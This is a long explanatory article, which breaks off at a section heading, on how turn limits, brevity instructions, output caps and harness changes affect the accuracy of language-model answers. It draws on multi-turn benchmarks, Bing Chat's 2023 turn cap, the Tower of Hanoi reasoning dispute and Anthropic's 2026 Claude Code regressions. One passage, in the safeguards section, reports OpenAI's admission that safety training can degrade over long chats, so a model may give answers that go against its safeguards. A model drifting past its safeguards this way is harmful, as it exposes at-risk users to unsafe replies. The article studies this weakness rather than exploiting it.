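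Some subscribers also doubt they get the advertised window. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reports complaints that Gemini chats lose earlier instructions after 25 to 30 messages, or about 16,000 tokens, on plans advertised with a million-token window. Google had not answered the outlet's questions by publication. These are users' impressions, and a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its window. But some users said AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did provide the full window. If a controlled test confirmed this, it would suggest that the app causes the problem.

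## Long conversations and limits on the number of turns

Answers can get worse in a long chat even when the whole conversation still fits in the context window. The model may guess at something the user hasn't said yet and base later answers on that guess. It may also repeat the kinds of mistakes that are already in the conversation, or have trouble finding the sentence it needs among many similar ones. A company can respond by limiting the number of turns, which makes the user start again with an empty context. This removes the guesses, mistakes and clutter, but also everything useful that the user has told the model.

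### Instructions split across messages

The best-known test of this problem is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces. One maths problem is to work out how long a boy needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how soon the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, one per turn.

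The answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving him with only 12 more per hour. A model that answers before the user mentions melting would probably say three hours. It then has to give up that answer when the last message arrives, and Laban and colleagues found that models often rely too heavily on their earlier attempts.

Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The tasks were Python code, database queries, API calls (commands to other software), school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each of three formats. The model received the original instruction in one message, all the pieces as a list in one message, or one piece per turn. These are the scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

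| Task | Original instruction | List of pieces | One piece per turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| API calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower with one piece per turn than with the original instruction. Giving the pieces together in a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. A full context window can't explain it either, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000, according to the 2026 conference version by Laban and colleagues. The scoring even favoured the split format, because a model got credit for its best attempt on any turn.

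Laban and colleagues then asked how much of the drop was lost ability and how much was lost reliability. They used the spread of scores over the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When instructions were split across several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile score fell from 82 to 71, but its 10th percentile score fell from 68 to 24. The model could still do most of what it had done before in a good run, but a user who has only one conversation can't count on getting a good run.

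Making models pick tokens less randomly helped much less when instructions were split across several messages than when they came in a single message. Even at the least random setting, GPT-4o's good and bad runs on split instructions were about 30 points apart. A small difference in an early reply can affect all the later ones.

This failure is hard to classify as a product limit or a model limit, because the model can solve the problem and the product has deleted nothing. Work on training suggests that much of the cause is learned behaviour in the weights. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small open-weight models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model to answer a split problem the way it answered the same problem in one message. On school maths, this closed 75–100% of the gap between split and single-message problems.

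The experiment is also narrower than its title suggests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse at translating a document when it arrived two sentences at a time than when they got it all at once. Each new message added separate work and didn't change the earlier answer. Performance may therefore drop much less in a long chat of unrelated questions than in a short one where the user keeps adding requirements.

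### The model's own earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies cause its later errors. They took finished conversations from Laban's benchmark and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a clear right answer, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. Some of these answers might have changed on any rerun. In a smaller test, a placeholder as long as the original reply helped just as much as the single word, so the benefit didn't come from having less text.

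Removing the replies raised scores on API calls by 0.223 but lowered them on code by 0.133, presumably because the earlier drafts contained usable work. On average, it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scores and raised those of the other four models. A turn limit removes both good and bad replies, so it could help some users of an app and harm others.

### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a simple task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt pairs common words with numbers. On each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

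Most of the models almost always got the first step right. But without thinking, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Some of this is expected, because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to about half after 69 steps.

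The accuracy of each step also fell as the conversation went on, which the accumulation of earlier errors can't explain by itself. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then checked whether the model added the right number on turn 100. They measured the addition from the model's previous total, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

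With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100. They made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so another wrong answer becomes more likely after a series of wrong answers.

Thinking removed the effect in this test. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or entirely wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, keeping only the most recent turns also helped. That works here because the next step needs only the latest total from the history. In the snowball problem, dropping older turns could delete the rate or the target.

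Other tests show that reasoning does not always solve the problem. The two reasoning models in Laban's original experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. They also wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and asked them to check these before solving the problem. On one set of hard competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8% with one wrong solution in its context. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on another set.

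Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. This result may differ from Sinha's because of the task. A model can add a number without looking at its old mistakes, but Cheng and colleagues required the models to examine theirs. Similarly, when a user writes "that's wrong, try again" in the same chat, the failed attempt is still in the conversation.

Earlier answers in a conversation can also make a model more confident in its next error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models put more probability on fewer answers after seeing earlier answers, even when those were wrong. Citation errors rise from turn to turn on most HalluHard subjects, perhaps for a similar reason.

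### Finding the right sentence in a long input

Most of the conversations in these tests were short, while real ones can run to hundreds of pages once a user adds documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate at 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by 7.45 percentage points for GLM 4.6 and by 22.6 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. With the longer inputs, models also more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned.

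Some newer models handle long contexts much better. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which prompts for reasoning puzzles were padded with other puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% with about 99,000 tokens in its context and 42.0% with about 790,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't measure any loss below 99,000 tokens, and extra puzzles are easier to ignore than an outdated version of the same fact.

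That difference between kinds of text may matter more than length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five small open models could look up a value in their prompts. With neutral filler, four of them stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those stayed that accurate up to 32,000. But a model lost most of its accuracy when the prompt included a few sentences that contradicted the right value. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected.

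Conversations naturally produce competing text of this kind. If a tenant pastes in three drafts of a lease, the conversation contains three subletting clauses, and perhaps the model's explanation of each. The two outdated drafts would probably do more harm than fifty turns of small talk. Starting a new conversation with only the signed version would remove the competing clauses.

### How much of the effect remains in current models

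Laban's team later repeated the split-instruction test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to giving the model all the pieces together in a list, and the older models lost about 36% on that basis. Results improved most on Python code, where some models lost only 10–20%.

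All five models that Li and colleagues tested scored lower when instructions were split across messages than when they were given whole. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points, followed by Grok 4.5 at 16.4 and GPT-4o at 19.3. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B are newer than GPT-4o but lost more, at 21.1 and 22.4 points. Grok had the highest score on whole instructions but lost more than Luna, so a high score on single messages doesn't guarantee robustness in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss on split questions both with and without document retrieval, so search doesn't solve the problem either.

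Tests with more natural follow-up questions also show declines, but the causes of these declines are harder to identify. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The automated judge didn't have the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Patients may ask harder questions later on, and the test can't separate this from the effect of conversation because, unlike Laban's, it has no single-message version containing the same information.

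### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant, in preview in February 2023 with no limit on turns. In some long conversations, it gave strange or rude replies. On 17 February, Microsoft capped use at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* quotes Microsoft as saying this was done "so the model won't get confused".

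According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft had seen Bing become repetitive or unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company argued that the cap would affect few people, because most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the following week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that many testers had asked for longer chats. It also said it had imposed the cap after "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing wouldn't typically find.

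Microsoft began raising the cap almost immediately. On 21 February, it allowed 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. It raised the limits to 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), and then to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By 31 March, the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

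The conversation cap had quadrupled in six weeks. On 8 March, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited engineering progress for the increase, but didn't say whether the engineers had changed the model's weights, its instructions or something else. The episode shows that a company can use a turn limit as a quick remedy while it works on a better one, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the cap prevented, or how many it caused by making users start again.

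### Quotas and length limits in current apps

Current assistants generally limit conversation length by token count, so one pasted contract may take up as much room as dozens of short questions. Compaction can let a chat continue past its context window, but some ChatGPT conversations still reach a maximum length and end, according to AI Toolbox. The user then has to start a new chat, as Bing testers did after turn 5, but with far more to carry over.

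A message quota restricts how much someone can use the assistant in a given period. The conversation is still there when they return, so the quota removes neither errors nor facts from the context. It could still affect accuracy by changing how people write. Someone with three messages left has a good reason to put every requirement into one message, which Laban's results support, but also a reason to skip the follow-up question that would have exposed a mistake.

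### Safeguards in long exchanges

Conversation length can also affect how a model handles dangerous situations. In August 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in distress. According to the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages possibly giving an answer that goes against its safeguards.

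OpenAI admitted this weakness in the model's behaviour but didn't say how often it occurs or after how many turns. The admission suggests that a safety test with only one message can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. A turn cap would limit users' exposure to these failures, but restarting the conversation would also erase earlier signs that someone was at risk, such as a mention of suicide on turn 3.

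OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to use more of a conversation's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates, including safety summaries, that help ChatGPT notice risk as it develops over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, and that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. Both figures are OpenAI's own results.

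### When a restart is worth it

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each turn has a 2% chance of introducing an error that lasts for the rest of the chat. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, after 30 turns and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10%, after 5 turns, so a five-turn cap looks like a large improvement by this measure alone.

But a user who needs 30 turns would have to restart five times. If each restart has a 10% chance of losing a fact that the final answer needs, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Counting both risks, the final answer has a 47% chance of resting on a planted error or a missing fact, slightly worse than the 45% without a cap. Small changes in the assumptions produce a clear winner:

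| Error risk per turn | Loss risk per restart | 30 turns without a cap | 30 turns, restarting every 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 10% | 45% | 47% |
| 2% | 2% | 45% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 14% | 42% |

In general, let e be the error risk per turn, r the loss risk per restart and k the number of turns allowed. The cap helps if

1 − r > (1 − e)ᵏ

A restart is worthwhile only if it is less likely to lose a needed fact than the k turns before it were to introduce an error. If each turn has a 2% chance of introducing an error (e) and the restart comes after 5 turns (k), the chance that the restart loses a needed fact (r) must be below 9.6%. As models become less likely to introduce errors, restarts have to preserve facts more reliably to be worthwhile.

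Errors cluster in certain conversations, perhaps the harder ones. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), models built a user interface and revised it over five requests. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9% of turns. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five turns in 23.4% of tasks, but it did so in 37.3%. A fixed cap on turns therefore interrupts many chats that were going well.

Errors can also appear before a conversation reaches the cap. Laban's instructions typically had three to five pieces, so most of the failed conversations could have fitted within Bing's five turns. In a smaller test on more complex instructions, GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 when the instruction was split across only two messages.

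Putting all the requirements in one message in a new chat will probably help more than repeating them in the old chat or restarting alone. On four of the tasks used by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the instructions were split across several messages. The average rose to 76.6 when all the instructions were repeated at the end of the same chat, and to 90.9 when they were given together in a single opening message. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. Users should check that list first, because summaries often leave out conditions.

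For an agent, even a complete list of requirements may not be enough, because its mistakes can have effects outside the chat. If an agent has booked the wrong flight, clearing its context doesn't cancel the booking. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that retried from a clean context repeated the failed action most often and were no more successful.

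A turn limit is therefore most likely to prevent errors when the next question is independent of the last, or when a chat has gone wrong and the user can restate the whole task in one message. It is most likely to cause errors when the answer depends on facts scattered over many turns and the user doesn't realise that the model no longer has them. For example, if a user mentions a peanut allergy on turn 1, that information can be lost when the chat is restarted, just as it can when the chat is truncated.

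## Instructions to be brief and caps on answer length

A product can also limit the length of a reply by putting an instruction such as "Answer in a few words" in the system prompt or by setting a cap on output tokens. The model reads the instruction before it starts and writes a shorter answer. A cap has no effect until the model reaches it, and then the text ends, even in the middle of a sentence.

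Suppose the tenant asks how much notice they must give before subletting, and the lease forbids subletting altogether. A full answer would correct the mistake, but a model told to answer in a few words may reply "30 days", a figure from the clause on moving out. Brevity can also remove qualifications, so that "Yes, with the landlord's written consent" becomes "Yes". And if the model isn't reasoning separately, it can only write out its working in the answer, so when told to give only a total, it has to produce the number without writing out the sum.

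A cap causes a different kind of error, because it can cut a reply off before it is complete. If a lease gives the landlord seven grounds for refusing a subtenant and the reply ends after the fifth, the tenant may think there are only five. The cut is harder to notice at the end of a line than in mid-sentence. Half a computer program will usually fail to run, but a table missing its last rows can look complete. The harness normally receives a code showing that the model hit the cap, but the user may not find out if the product ignores the code and presents the reply as complete.

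### Short answers to misleading questions

The most direct test of brevity instructions comes from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models would repeat misinformation, using 876 questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical articles and similar material. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins an election. In a sample wrong answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

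Each model gave about half its answers under neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and the rest under instructions to be brief. Three of the 17 tested models then voted on whether each answer presented the satirical claim as fact.

Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20 percentage points. According to *That is all*, a blog post relaying press coverage of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. If those figures are right, Gemini's failure rate more than doubled, from 16% to 36%, with no change to the model's weights.

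In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) attributes the drop to a lack of space, since a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a false answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges would have accepted "No such plan exists", which is only four words. Perhaps a request for a few words also makes the model respond as if the question has a simple factual answer.

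Instructions to be brief can also hurt models that are not easily misled. All three Claude models did worse when told to be brief, but in another of Giskard's tests, users who confidently stated false claims did not significantly sway them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern.

Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which can check a question's premise before they write a short answer, so the effect may be smaller in current assistants. The questions were also designed to mislead, so a company that asks for short answers to ordinary questions shouldn't expect to lose 20 points. But limits on length can also make answers worse when the question isn't a trick, since Anthropic measured a loss of quality from word limits in Claude Code.

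### When brevity helps

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a large benefit from short answers. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then answered these problems under three instructions. The "brief" instruction allowed up to 50 words for maths and one sentence of explanation for multiple-choice questions. The last column is for prompts that asked only for the answer.

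| | No length limit | Brief | Answer only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four larger models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Three small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

Hakim concludes that writing at length leads large models to make mistakes on easy problems. The last column also supports the concern that leaving out the working causes errors, because both groups did worse when they gave only the answer than when they could explain it briefly.

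The true gain from brevity is probably less than 26 points. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would tend to raise their scores. The instruction to be brief also told models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, which the ordinary prompt didn't, and the grading program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer in it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer formatting. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but doesn't report separate figures for each instruction. On yes-or-no reading questions, where the ordinary prompt also specified the format, brevity didn't narrow the gap between large and small models.

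These problems were also only 7.7% of the total. If brevity raised the large models' scores on them by 26.3 points and didn't lower scores on the rest, their overall score would rise by about 2 points. Hakim didn't test brevity on the other 92.3%, where longer working may help.

A model can also learn to be concise in training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes small models for images and text trained on concise examples. They used 47 to 64 tokens per correct answer with competitive accuracy, while the wordiest comparison model used about 40 times as many. Short answers are therefore not necessarily less accurate, but because the study compares different models, it doesn't show how an instruction to be brief would affect a model trained to write at length.

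### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about output caps began with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

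The number of moves grows quickly. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out every move. They did well on small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

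Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, argued that the experiment had confused an inability to reason with a limit on length. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the arithmetic is:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Share of the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
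| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written the full answer for 13 or more discs within the limit, however well it reasoned. The answer for 12 discs would fit if the model used no more than about 23,000 tokens on reasoning. The instructions also asked models to include complete move lists in their reasoning, and a model that wrote the list twice would exceed the limit at 12 discs but not at 11. Apple's revised paper leaves out stacks of more than 12 discs.

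The cap can't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the answer needs only 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that the models stopped before they had to. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". It would have stopped out of habit or because it misjudged how much room it had, and raising the cap wouldn't necessarily change that.

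Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end. The first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten. This is the best evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. They could evidently express the method in code, which is enough for someone who can run the program. But standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, and writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself.

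Lawsen was clearly right that another puzzle, River Crossing, included cases with no solution. In it, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple's original test included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, so those failures reflected neither the model's ability nor a product limit. The revised paper keeps only the smaller cases and reports that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in just 11 moves.

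### Later tests of the collapse

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position that the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, which suggests that answer length was not the main problem. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the tightness of the rules mattered more than the number of moves. The model handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three.

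*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight discs with a cap of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the cap, and the paper concludes that the token limit wasn't the main constraint.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure that was also a confident error. The small model Qwen3-4B had to move seven discs, which takes 127 moves. It made its first illegal move at step 23, continued to step 63 and then reported that all the discs were on the right peg. Moving six discs takes 63 moves. A user who didn't check the moves could mistake the answer for a finished solution.

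Splitting the task more finely can make a large difference. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, by dividing the work into tiny steps. In this approach, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) explain in *LEAD*, the harness gives the model only the current position, prompts it for one move and then starts afresh. They supplied the winning strategy to four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and found that single steps generally worked better than one long answer. With up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate on any one Hanoi step was at most 8%, low enough for repeated votes on each move to remove most mistakes.

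Voting worked less well on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places. On a few hard steps, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong move. Working one step at a time, o4-mini failed beyond 11 counters a side, but it reached 13 when Pushkin and Abbé also had it look several moves ahead. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13 a side, far too few for an output cap to matter.

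Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, disagree with Apple about why the model fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the first part of a ten-disc solution and gave them a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out the relevant parts of its text. These errors build up until the model writes a wrong token. On this account, the model can still reason, but the failure comes from the model, not the output cap.

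As in the test of running totals, even a small fixed chance of error per step adds up. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 77% chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake, but only a 2% chance of completing 4,095. But Apple's results don't fit a fixed error rate. A first mistake around move 40 suggests a rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but it was almost perfect. So errors must become more likely as the stack grows. Raju and Netrapalli likewise found that a formula with a constant, independent error rate fitted their results poorly.

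The collapse also occurs in models that Apple didn't test. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and still found sharp drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain difficulty. Newer models may get further before they fail. An assistant that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a program, as Lawsen's models did.

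### Errors per claim and errors per answer

One wrong move makes a Tower of Hanoi solution invalid, but a long answer to an ordinary question can contain a mistake and still be useful. A longer answer also makes more claims, any of which could be wrong. If an answer makes n claims and each has a chance e of being false, the expected number of errors is n × e. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

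An instruction to be brief can raise one of these measures and lower the other. In the invented example below, it doubles the error rate per claim but cuts the number of claims from 20 to 4.

| | Claims | Error rate per claim | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One long answer | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 64% |
| One short answer | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 34% |
| Five short answers | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 88% |

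The short answer is better for someone who needs only the main point, even though each of its claims is less reliable. Someone who needs all 20 facts would have to ask five times and would get twice as many errors as in the long answer. In the HalluHard tests, however, Claude Opus 4.5 made more unsupported claims at high effort, mainly because it made more claims. Giskard's scores can't be used to tell which effect is larger in practice, because its judges gave each answer a single verdict instead of counting claims.

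Counting false claims also misses what a short answer leaves out. If the lease allows subletting only with written consent, "Yes, you can sublet" might pass as one correct claim. A longer answer that explains the consent requirement but gets the landlord's deadline for replying wrong would count as containing an error, even though it would leave the tenant better off.

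## Product changes that lowered quality while the weights stayed the same

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that lowered the quality of its work. It cut the default reasoning effort, accidentally deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. Researchers have tested similar limits under controlled conditions, but these affected paying customers, many of whom concluded that the model itself had become worse.

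Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which came out on 23 April, gives these dates:

| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

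The changes also affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, but not developers who called the models directly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the weights did not change, and the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the harness, not the models. Both relied on Anthropic's account.

### A lower default effort

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to "high" by default. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Claude Code sends an effort level with every request, so Anthropic could reduce the reasoning for everyone who hadn't chosen a level by sending "medium" instead.

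In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse than high on most tasks but was much faster. Even when the loss is small on most tasks, it can be larger on the hardest ones. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

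According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Pro subscribers had no way to change the default back in Cowork or the Claude desktop app.

### Reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that Claude can see on later turns why it made each edit. Anthropic also uses prompt caching, storing recently processed text so that it doesn't have to process it again for the next request. If the user stays away long enough, Anthropic deletes the stored text to make room.

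When a user returns to an idle Claude Code session, Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again, which takes time and uses up more of the user's allowance. To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. But a bug made Claude Code clear it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

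For example, a programmer might ask Claude to speed up a database query. Claude works out that the obvious fix would break the nightly backup, so it makes a different edit, and the programmer goes to lunch. When the programmer returns, Claude can still see its edit but not its reason for it. This loss was intended, but the bug also made Claude keep losing its new reasoning throughout the afternoon. It might try the obvious fix, discover the problem with the backup, and then forget that too. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the task in progress.

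The official ARC-AGI-3 harness caused a similar loss by discarding reasoning after each action. Anthropic doesn't quantify the damage in Claude Code, but it says the bug explains why users found Claude forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because a cache can reuse only text that hasn't changed, and Claude Code was changing the history on every turn.

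The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code in their work, partly because it appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. An internal experiment changed how messages were queued, and another changed how the program displayed thinking, which accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

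### Word limits that passed the first tests

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt's lines with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

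Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give the results of the others. If a company runs enough evaluations, the score on one may fall by chance, though a drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also says that the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% may not be the whole effect.

One plausible explanation for the loss is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what it plans to do next, and a 25-word limit forces it to leave some of this out. But few individual users would notice a 3% loss. An assistant that used to complete 80 out of 100 tasks would now complete about 78. The word limits also can't explain the complaints from March, because Anthropic hadn't added the limits yet.

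### Why it looked like a worse model

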